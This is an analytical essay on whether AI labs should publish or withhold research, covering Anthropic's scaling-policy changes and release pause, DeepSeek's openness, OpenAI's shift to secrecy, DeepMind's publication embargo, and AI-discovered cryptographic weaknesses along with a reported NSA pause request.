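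Some of the training methods earn money, the best-known being reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns from the ratings. Critics have asked whether this counts as safety research, since it also makes a better product. Anthropic says it does, because later safety methods built on it. Commercial pressure therefore encourages some kinds of safety work more than others. A company selling a chatbot has commercial reasons to pay for better behaviour, but much weaker reasons to pay for a test that might show the chatbot is unfit to sell.

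Managers can also move people between teams. In late November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely from building and running models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Few independent safety institutes could find that many experienced engineers at once, though Anthropic's managers also decide how long they stay in those roles.

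The commercial model may eventually produce donors, which it lacked at the start. Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. Lichtenberg reports that they own about 240 million shares each, which makes the pledges worth roughly $110 billion at the listing price. How much of that would go to AI safety is unknown.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy set levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level. Critics of the industry took this commitment seriously.

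On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew that commitment. It now promises only what it will do alone, and sets out separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the current version of the policy, Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

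In its announcement of the change, Anthropic also said it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic had implemented an earlier set of safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, "at reasonable costs", but some of the later ones might be beyond any single company. It could have kept its promise by defining the later levels so that they were easy to meet, and it deserves some credit for saying openly that it would not.

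Karnofsky (2026) offered a personal defence of the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic had always allowed for revision in the old policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair answer to a charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means the pledge was weaker than outsiders who relied on it thought.

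Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, requires a delay in two situations, both involving models able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. In a close race against careless competitors, which is the case most people worry about, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

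A lab with no customers would face the same dilemma if it wanted to stay at the frontier, so the change is better evidence of the effects of competition than of selling products. Sales do make the dilemma worse, because a company that falls behind loses the income that pays for its next model.

### The calls to leave, and Anthropic's answer

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, a post urging safety-minded staff to quit. On 18 November, as Anthropic prepared to go public, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the withdrawn commitment to pause. The Next Web reported that Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark were among the signers,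 and the Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The prospectus gives the accusation some support. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei responds to both criticisms. He still thinks a halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the world would lose the benefits. He denies that a Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. According to Nolan, he wants legal limits on self-improvement, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly stronger model may help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

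Bengio and Amodei are in effect both relying on companies' desire to hire careful people, but in opposite ways. If companies copy whatever attracts careful recruits, they should also respond when careful people refuse to work for them. But those who leave can no longer object from inside, and a lab can replace them with people who worry less. Nobody has good evidence on whether the pressure from refusals outweighs the loss of careful people inside the labs.

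### What Anthropic has held back

The essay also reported the clearest case so far of a commercial lab refusing to release its models. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers that detect misuse were "not yet at the standard" that stronger models required. Johnson reported that the company had separately limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. Press accounts differ on what else it postponed. Johnson describes a six-week delay to the latest model's release, while Nolan reports that Anthropic pushed back the training of its next generation by at least six weeks. Both say the company could extend the delay in January if it is not satisfied with its progress.

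This goes further than some readers of the prospectus had expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators by itself but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. As part of this, the company postponed planned launches and took staff off building models.

But Anthropic risked fairly little by being cautious at that point. It had just raised some $79 billion, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the news. Six weeks is also short enough that customers have little reason to move elsewhere. The delay is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic would accept a delay that investors would punish.

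Two earlier episodes are limited evidence of whether a commercial lab would hold back a model. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against them, so the controls are no evidence of its willingness to hold back. Anthropic also clashed with the US Department of War over military use of Claude, and the department moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers. Anthropic risked a large customer on principle in that case, but the dispute was over how the customer could use a model already on sale.

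There is some evidence of pressure in the other direction. In early September, shortly before it filed its public prospectus, Anthropic promised customers that its new models would interrupt them 85% less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% less often on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). At the time, OpenAI was warning its customers that new safeguards might block legitimate work. Fewer interruptions may just mean fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But within three months Anthropic had decided that its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for the models it wanted to release next.

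## The case for publishing

Yann LeCun is the best-known defender of open AI research. When Facebook, now Meta, hired him in 2013 to set up its research lab, FAIR, he made open publication a condition of taking the job. He argues that no company has a monopoly on good ideas, so a lab that shares its results can expect to get back more than it gives away. He also thinks that researchers who keep their work inside a company easily fool themselves about how good it is.

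When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many people concluded that China was overtaking the United States in AI. LeCun answered in a widely shared post that open models were overtaking closed ones. DeepSeek had benefited from open work, including Meta's PyTorch software and Llama models. It had also added ideas of its own, which others could use because DeepSeek published them.

Yann LeCun's case for publishing is partly about public benefit. He considers open source essential to innovation in business and universities, and to countries that want technological independence, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*. But much of his case appeals to a lab's self-interest. Publishing may help a lab hire good people, learn from those who build on its work, find its own mistakes and spread tools that suit it.

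LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has promised to publish its findings and release much of its code, according to VKTR. AMI has no product yet, so it loses no sales by publishing, and the promise will mean more once it has something a competitor would pay to copy.

### What scientists will give up to publish

An employer that lets scientists publish may be able to pay them less. To measure the difference, Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs. Comparing salaries across people would have misled him, because the ablest scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. He therefore compared offers that the same person had received before choosing a job. His sample contained 66 people with 166 offers between them. In simplified form, he estimated

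log(salary) = a + b × P + error,

where *a* is the general level of pay that a particular scientist can command, and P is 1 if the offer allows publishing and 0 if it does not. When Stern ignored the differences between people, *b* was close to zero. When he allowed for them, it was −0.27, which means that employers who let a scientist publish offered roughly a quarter less.

The estimate is uncertain because it depends on the fewer than one in ten offers that did not allow publishing. When Stern left out university jobs, the discount shrank and was only marginally significant. Scientists also vary widely in how much they value publishing. *The Price of Silence*, which uses a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some would give it up without extra pay. Those who wanted to advance knowledge asked for more money to stop than those who saw papers mainly as a way to get a better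 job. Abler scientists also asked for more, which supports LeCun's view that secrecy most deters the people a lab most wants.

AI researchers probably share this preference, but Stern's percentage can't be applied to AI salaries in 2026. The biologists he studied had offers averaging a little over $60,000. Large technology companies have tried to lure DeepSeek's core researchers with packages worth tens of millions of yuan, and in some cases over 100 million (about $15 million), according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026). Few people would give up a quarter of such a package for the right to publish. And very few employers that allow open publication also train the strongest models, so a researcher who wants to work on those models and joins a closed lab may still care about publishing.

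Openness may help a lab keep its researchers, but it hasn't removed the need to compete on pay. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that the company loses far fewer staff than its rivals do. But DeepSeek had trouble matching its rivals' offers, and 虎嗅网 lists this among the pressures that led the company to take outside money.

### Ideas and corrections from outside

Companies may also publish to learn. Stern describes taking part in open science as a possible "ticket of admission", because a company whose scientists publish may hear about other people's discoveries sooner and in more detail. Earlier research on drug companies had found that those with strong incentives to publish were about 40% more productive in research. Stern warns against crediting all of this advantage to learning. If such a company pays its scientists 20% less, and salaries make up two-thirds of its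 research budget, it can hire nearly 15% more of them. By his rough calculation, this could explain about 40% of the productivity advantage. Better scientists may also choose such companies.

When a lab publishes its methods, outsiders can correct them, as happened with the method used to train DeepSeek's R1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. DeepSeek had published the formula in 2024. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and colleagues showed that the formula was biased because it divided the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. Each word of a long wrong answer was therefore penalised less than each word of a short one, which encouraged the model to write at greater length when it was wrong. They proposed a simple correction that DeepSeek and all its competitors could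 use for free.

Researchers can check a formula with mathematics and a small model, but most universities don't have the chips to check a claim about a training run that used thousands of them. The benefit LeCun describes is therefore smallest for the largest experiments, unless rich competitors check the results and publish what they find.

### Tools that suit their maker

PyTorch, the software developed at FAIR for building neural networks, shows how a company can gain from giving a tool away. OpenAI adopted it as its standard in 2020, and most of the field uses it. New recruits arrive at Meta already knowing it, and chip makers make sure their products work with it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar case for Llama in 2024, writing that he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system.

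DeepSeek has a similar interest in Chinese chips. Liang told investors that these had been hard to use because they lacked the kind of software available for Nvidia's. *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* (孔, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released some of its own software for Huawei's Ascend chips on 30 September 2026. Every developer who starts writing for Ascend makes those chips a more practical alternative to Nvidia's for DeepSeek too.

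### DeepSeek's reasons

DeepSeek is the best current test of whether a company can stay near the frontier while giving its models away. Liang launched it in 2023 and funded it from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). The fund reportedly manages more than 70 billion yuan and makes about 5 billion yuan a year in profit. With that money, Liang could decide to publish without having to persuade investors or worry much about customers.

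He has since taken on both. In June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, of about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), and Liang himself put in about 20 billion yuan. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) calls the arrangement unusual. A second round in October raised nearly $16 billion, partly from state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. 孔 reports that the company is preparing to list in Shanghai in 2027 and that its annualised revenue doubled to $1 billion in about three months.

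Liang explained his thinking to investors in May, in a meeting that lasted nearly four hours, and a transcript leaked in July. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) warns that speech-recognition software produced the text and that DeepSeek has not confirmed it. Investors told 李 and 温 that it was genuine (*梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 2026). *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Liang also paused the second funding round after his remarks spread online, which he is unlikely to have done if the transcript were forged.

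He told the investors that DeepSeek sets its staff no performance targets and relies on a shared vision to hold them together. He said that this vision requires openness, and that giving work away makes people proud of it. When DeepSeek cut the price of one model to a quarter, many employees cheered in the company's group chat. He thought that Z.ai, a Chinese competitor, was open only because it felt it had to be.

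His commercial argument was that if AI ends up accounting for a tenth of the world's economic output, a company that tries to keep all of it will meet so much resistance that it fails. A company content with a small share will still be enormous, he said, and more likely to succeed.

Liang said DeepSeek's low prices protect its income, even though anyone can download its models and sell access to them. DeepSeek sets its prices so that a server pays for itself in ten months, which he called a sixfold profit (over five years, the server would earn back its price six times). Other companies run the models less efficiently and can't make money at that price. If DeepSeek wanted a hundredfold profit, he said, somebody satisfied with twentyfold would undercut it.

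Liang also said that DeepSeek could double its prices without losing much usage. By his own account, then, openness loses DeepSeek little money only because it passes up revenue that a closed company would collect. 虎嗅网's June article contradicts his claim that there is no loss, reporting that many businesses run the models on their own machines and avoid paying DeepSeek.

In October DeepSeek gave away part of the advantage Liang had described by releasing DeepInfer, the software that distributes users' requests among its chips. DeepInfer handles 155 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day on a single cluster. Competitors can now learn to run DeepSeek's models more cheaply. Liang may expect to stay ahead of them in other ways, or he may care less about the income than most founders do. Either way, the release is better evidence that he means what he says than anything in the transcript.

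### Open weights are not open research

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, and Liang says these are the same weights it runs for its own customers. A model's weights let other people run it, adapt it and study its internal workings, but they don't reveal how the lab made it, so a lab could release the weights of every model it trains and still keep its research secret. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) points out that most labs that call their models open source release neither the training code nor a clear description of the training data. "Open weight" is therefore the more accurate term.

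DeepSeek discloses more than that. Its reports describe the design of its models, the stages of training and the chips it used. The R1 report also described two failed approaches, so other labs could avoid repeating them. But DeepSeek did not release R1's training data or training code. Within days of R1's release, the AI company Hugging Face started a public project, Open R1, to rebuild the missing parts.

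In September 2025 *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, after eight referees reviewed it. Few major language models had gone through a journal's peer review. The referees got DeepSeek to add details about its data and safety, and to tone down language that made the model sound human. In the paper, DeepSeek put the cost of turning an existing model, V3, into R1 at $294,000. That excludes the cost of V3 itself, whose final training run DeepSeek had put at about $5.6 million, and of all the earlier experiments.

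Peer review made DeepSeek's R1 paper clearer and more candid. But it came eight months after the model, and by then other researchers had already tested the main ideas. The referees also could not rebuild R1 from what DeepSeek had released.

Ai2, a Seattle non-profit, publishes the training data and code for its Olmo language models, along with copies of the models saved at intermediate stages of training. Its OlmoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match the wording of an answer. Researchers can use the data to check whether a model solved a test problem or had already seen the solution, which nobody outside DeepSeek can do properly with R1.

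Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, founded Ai2 in 2014. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to a five-year open-model project led by Ai2. That is about a hundredth of what DeepSeek raised in October 2026, and Ai2's largest Olmo 3 model, from late 2025, is about a twentieth of the size of DeepSeek's R1. Ai2 shows that a lab can publish everything, but not that it can do so at the frontier. Companies also have a legal reason to publish less, because publishing training data shows copyright holders exactly what a lab copied.

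### Would a leading lab stay open?

Sceptics say openness is a strategy for labs that are behind. Such a lab has fewer secrets worth keeping, and free models win it users and attention it could not win on quality. OpenAI's history supports this view. It released GPT-1 freely and GPT-2 in stages, then kept the weights of GPT-3 and its main later models private. OpenAI said it was worried about misuse, but Björkegren notes that other observers saw the industry become secretive just as the models became worth money.

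DeepSeek is behind too. Liang put the gap with the United States at 12 to 18 months and blamed a shortage of chips, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). He promised that even DeepSeek's strongest models would be open, because he saw no benefit in closing them. 机构调研记's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) reports that he also called openness the "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size, because small companies lack the resources to exploit its work and large ones are too badly organised. That reasoning depends on DeepSeek's position and might change if the company grew much bigger. Still, a lab's motives don't affect the value of what it has already published, and researchers can use R1's methods whatever Liang's reasons for releasing them.

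The leading Chinese labs did not, as a group, close their models during 2026. 孔 reports that by late October MiniMax had released the weights of M3.1 Flash, Moonshot had released those of its flagship Kimi K3.1 Pro, and StepFun had released those of a preview of Step 5. DeepSeek was publishing more of its software than before. There were exceptions even before 2026, such as Alibaba's decision in 2025 not to release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time. The releases also don't show whether the labs have started to leave more out of their technical reports.

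None of these companies is obliged to stay open. Before DeepSeek's first outside funding round, Liang controlled over 80% of the company, so its openness depended largely on his convictions. A stock-market listing will bring in shareholders who may not share them. Meta's experience is a warning, since Joelle Pineau, the public face of its open approach, and LeCun both left in 2025. A university that builds its research on a company's free models has no guarantee that the company will release more.

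A lab cannot take back a model once its weights are public. Meta announced the first Llama on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers, but by 3 March somebody had leaked them. Meta tried at first to have the copies removed, but in July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Users benefit because no company can withdraw a model they depend on or change it without their consent. However, anyone can also strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot fix flaws in copies it doesn't control.

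A published method is as permanent as a released model, but using it takes skill, data and many chips, while a downloaded model works straight away. A lab that fears misuse by individuals therefore has more reason to hold back weights than papers. If it fears rival labs more, the papers may be the greater risk, because those labs already have the chips.

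## The case for withholding results

Labs withhold research to keep a commercial advantage, or to keep dangerous knowledge away from people who would misuse it. These reasons should lead to different rules about what to withhold, because the results competitors most want may be harmless, and the most dangerous results may have no commercial value. But both kinds of secrecy look alike from outside, and labs have often given both reasons for the same decision.

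### Protecting an investment

The commercial argument for withholding results is that publishing lets competitors use them without paying for the experiments, which take up most of a lab's research compute. If every lab could copy every result immediately, each would have a reason to let the others fund the research, and less of it would be done.

In many industries patents solve this problem, because an inventor describes the invention publicly and gets a temporary monopoly in return. But patents protect training methods poorly, because a competitor can copy a method inside its own data centre, where the patent holder can't see it. Labs therefore have to rely on secrecy to protect their methods.

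The transformer is the usual example of how publishing can help a competitor. Google researchers described the design in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, and OpenAI used it the following year for the first GPT model. Google also gained from publishing, since thousands of outsiders improved the design and Gemini relies on it. But OpenAI used the design to build ChatGPT before Google released a comparable product.

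A head start of some months may be enough for a lab to recover its costs, if secrecy really provides one. The need to recover costs justifies keeping a method from competitors, but not from a regulator or an outside safety researcher who has agreed to keep it confidential.

### Bostrom on openness and racing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that open research could be dangerous in the long run. His 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately, because he expected them to have different effects. He thought more openness would mostly do good in the short term, but he was less sure about the period when somebody comes close to building very advanced AI.

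His main concern was that publishing narrows the gap between the leading lab and its competitors. Suppose a careful lab is a year ahead of its nearest competitor and needs six months of extra testing to make its system safe. It can do the testing and still finish first. If it has published its methods all along and the competitor is only two months behind, it will lose the race by doing the same tests. Openness about code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could therefore make it impossible for any lab to win while using a safety method that takes time or makes its system less capable.

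Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good for both present and future generations. He found other kinds of openness harder to judge, partly because the answer may depend on whose welfare counts. People alive today could benefit from getting advanced AI sooner, while future generations have more to lose if somebody builds it carelessly.

One objection is that secrecy also makes it easier for one company or government to gain control of the technology to the exclusion of others. Another is that a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to this in one narrow case, but a lab that has made no such commitment could use its lead to win customers.

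It is also hard to publish safety techniques without publishing product techniques. Training on human feedback makes a model both better behaved and easier to sell, so a lab that followed Bostrom's advice would sometimes help its competitors improve their products.

### When publishing helps defenders

Bostrom was thinking mainly about competing developers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) considered people who might use published research to do harm. The same research can also help others prevent that harm, so they asked what determines which side gains more from publication.

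The case for withholding a result depends on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill and equipment to use it. It also depends on how many people will work on a remedy once they know about the problem, whether a remedy exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

Disclosing software flaws usually favours defenders. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser tells the company that makes it, which writes a fix that most users receive automatically. The researcher then publishes the details. Criminals may have been close to finding the same flaw, and the prospect of publication pushes slow companies to act sooner. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives companies 90 days to fix them.

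People in computer security have learned to distrust secrecy. Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion, along with vocabulary, from computer security, and warned that it might not hold for AI. A new AI method may have no manufacturer to warn and nothing to correct. If a paper shows how to produce convincing false news stories cheaply, it exposes a weakness in readers that nobody can fix as quickly as a software bug.

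Publication can still help in such cases. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), by Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and Ai2, describes Grover, a model that generates false news. Other detectors told Grover's stories from human-written ones 73% of the time, while a detector built from Grover itself did so 92% of the time, which is a good reason to give the generator to people who build detectors. But a detector protects readers only where somebody runs it, and one with 92% accuracy would still make many mistakes on a large social network.

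Secrecy works best when knowledge is hard to rediscover. In *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), Richard Rhodes describes how, in 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard got colleagues in the United States to withhold measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists had tested impure graphite, rejected it and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them, but the case shows how valuable withholding a result can be. AI labs can seldom expect as much from secrecy, because several of them are working on the same problems with similar tools.

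### How OpenAI's reasons changed

When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015, they said they would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, because someone unscrupulous with enough hardware might use their work to build an unsafe system. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". The email, which OpenAI made public in 2024 during its legal dispute with Musk, shows that safety was an early reason for planned secrecy and that openness was partly a hiring policy.

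OpenAI gave the public a milder version in its Charter of April 2018. It wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. This forecast is close to Bostrom's division between what to share and what to hold back. The clause doesn't mention competition, and OpenAI had no commercial arm until the following year, which makes it more likely that OpenAI meant what it wrote. But the forecast also gave the company a respectable explanation for anything it later withheld.

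GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, was the first big test of withholding results. OpenAI published a paper on the model but released only a small version, with 124 million weights. It withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion, saying that people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. This was a staged release, in which a developer starts with smaller or restricted versions of a model. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November. Meanwhile, researchers at four outside institutions studied the full model under agreements with the company.

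Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity by exaggerating the danger. But the delay produced some useful evidence. A survey by researchers at Cornell University found that readers rated text from the full model only slightly more credible than text from the version OpenAI had released in August. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

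In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full GPT-2 model, which they said would cost about $50,000 in computing to reproduce. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, attackers could have obtained the knowledge anyway within six months. OpenAI's paper had made this easier by describing the model's design. The company said it withheld the weights for fear of misuse by individuals, and publishing most of the science was consistent with that reason.

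When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it again published a long paper, but it sold access to the model over the internet and never released the weights. It explained that sales would help pay for research, that few organisations could run such a large model, and that it could cut off customers who misused it. Only the last reason concerns danger. Unlike the delayed release of GPT-2, this arrangement included no plan to eventually give everyone the model.

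With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI stopped publishing the science as well. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* omitted the model's design and size, the hardware, the amount of compute, the training data and the training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI did publish a system card about the model's risks, as readers of its Charter would have expected. It also planned to give more details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

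Sutskever was franker about which reason mattered more. He told The Verge that month that many companies wanted to build the same thing, and that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years. Five years earlier, the company had predicted that it would become more secretive for safety reasons, but by its chief scientist's account, competition was now the main reason.

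### How a lab withholds a paper

A lab's publication review is its internal process for deciding whether, when and in what form to make a result public. At most labs, reviewers check for errors and confidential data, and at some they also consider whether a competitor could use the result.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, after speaking to seven current and former Google DeepMind researchers, reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could exploit or results that made Gemini look bad beside other models. One current researcher said they could not imagine it publishing the transformer paper now.

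A current employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had stopped research showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than its rivals, especially GPT-4. The employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it feared OpenAI would see the paper as a hostile act. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers about security flaws, and said it regularly published them after giving the affected companies time to fix the flaws.

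Google DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. The person close to the company added that the rules were meant to help researchers, who had been frustrated when papers they had spent months on failed the review. DeepMind was still publishing hundreds of papers a year.

The embargo is commercial, since it reportedly applied to papers judged strategic. The reported blocking of unflattering results instead protects the company's reputation, because a finding that Gemini is less safe than GPT-4 gives competitors no method and attackers little help. The newspaper did not name its sources, some of whom had left the company, but Google's reply did not dispute the six-month delay.

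Google keeps its publication rules internal, so outsiders cannot check whether the embargo still applies in December 2026. They also cannot tell from a published paper whether it was held for six months awaiting permission or took six months longer to write.

Besides reviewing publications, labs limit what their own staff know, because people change jobs and talk to friends elsewhere. Dario Amodei told Patel in August 2023 that Anthropic shared each of its "compute multipliers", ideas that make training more efficient, only with people who needed to know about it. Very few employees could then leak all of the secrets, though many could leak one. He compared the method to those of intelligence agencies.

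OpenAI has a similar practice, called "tenting". The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that staff working on OpenAI's o1 reasoning model had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in a shared office. The company tightened its security further after DeepSeek released R1, which OpenAI suspected had been trained partly on its own models' outputs.

Restricting information to those who need to know it can hinder research. Scientists cannot spot mistakes in projects they have no access to, or notice that two teams have the same problem. Safety staff may need access to several projects at once, and a strict rule could exclude them.

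### Two decisions about cryptography

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. On 5 December, it announced jointly with OpenAI that their models had found other weaknesses in cryptography, but it refused to describe them.

Cryptography protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a key. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could solve some of the problems now in common use. The US standards agency NIST has therefore approved replacements, several of them based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

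Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found a new quantum attack on some problems of this kind, as Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows roughly as

2^((log n)^c),

where *n* is the size of the problem and *c* is a constant. An attack that takes exponential time needs something like 2^n steps. As *n* grows, the first expression becomes far smaller than the second, so making the keys longer adds less protection than cryptographers had believed. At the sizes people use now, however, the new attack is slower than older ones.

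Anthropic sent the results on 16 November to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside specialists. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need a large quantum computer and far more computation than the best earlier attacks on the NIST standards, which were well beyond practical reach. Other findings in the collection strengthened the case for a different type of lattice system. The panel welcomed such research by AI labs, provided they disclose it responsibly.

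The results announced on 5 December concern weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. In the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries.

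Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria explain most of the difference. Nobody can use the lattice attack now, but the other weaknesses might be usable against working systems. Designers also need the details of the lattice attack to judge which of the new systems will last, preferably before they come into wide use. CIRG used those details to recommend higher security levels, combinations of different systems, and more alternatives to structured lattices.

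A warning gives users of the older cryptography most of what they need. The remedy is to replace it with the new standards, and a bank can start doing so without knowing how the attack works. Because an attacker needs the method, the two companies could help defenders a good deal while telling attackers fairly little, which is seldom possible with a paper on AI. But replacement is slow, and even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027.

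Secrecy has disadvantages even here. Outside cryptographers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are, and an organisation with thousands of systems doesn't know which to replace first. Secrecy is also unlikely to last, since two companies made such discoveries independently within months of each other and a third could do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. These points support continuing the research, which a lab can do without publishing what it finds.

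### When the government asks

The lab normally makes its own commercial and safety decisions. In this case the US government also had a say, and its role is still disputed.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and protects the government's own, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The next day the New York Times reported that weeks earlier the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

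VandeHei (2026), in the Axios report *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likewise said that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause, though it was unclear whether all had done so. Private talks had been going on since the summer. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

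Reuters added details on 7 December in a story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Citing two people familiar with the matter, it reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had slowed almost to a stop in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. If so, the lattice papers were presumably based on work from before the pause, or the pause did not cover them.

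The next day the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The reports of a request came from three established news organisations, which relied on unnamed people. The joint statement of 5 December mentions consultation with the government but no pause. The closest any company has come to confirming the request is a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told a podcast that the government had correctly decided that it should settle how such work proceeds and "who sees what when".

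Geo News also reported that the NSA was considering lasting rules, which might require people in the AI industry to hold government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and might let the agency see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Governments often require clearances for contractors on secret projects but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

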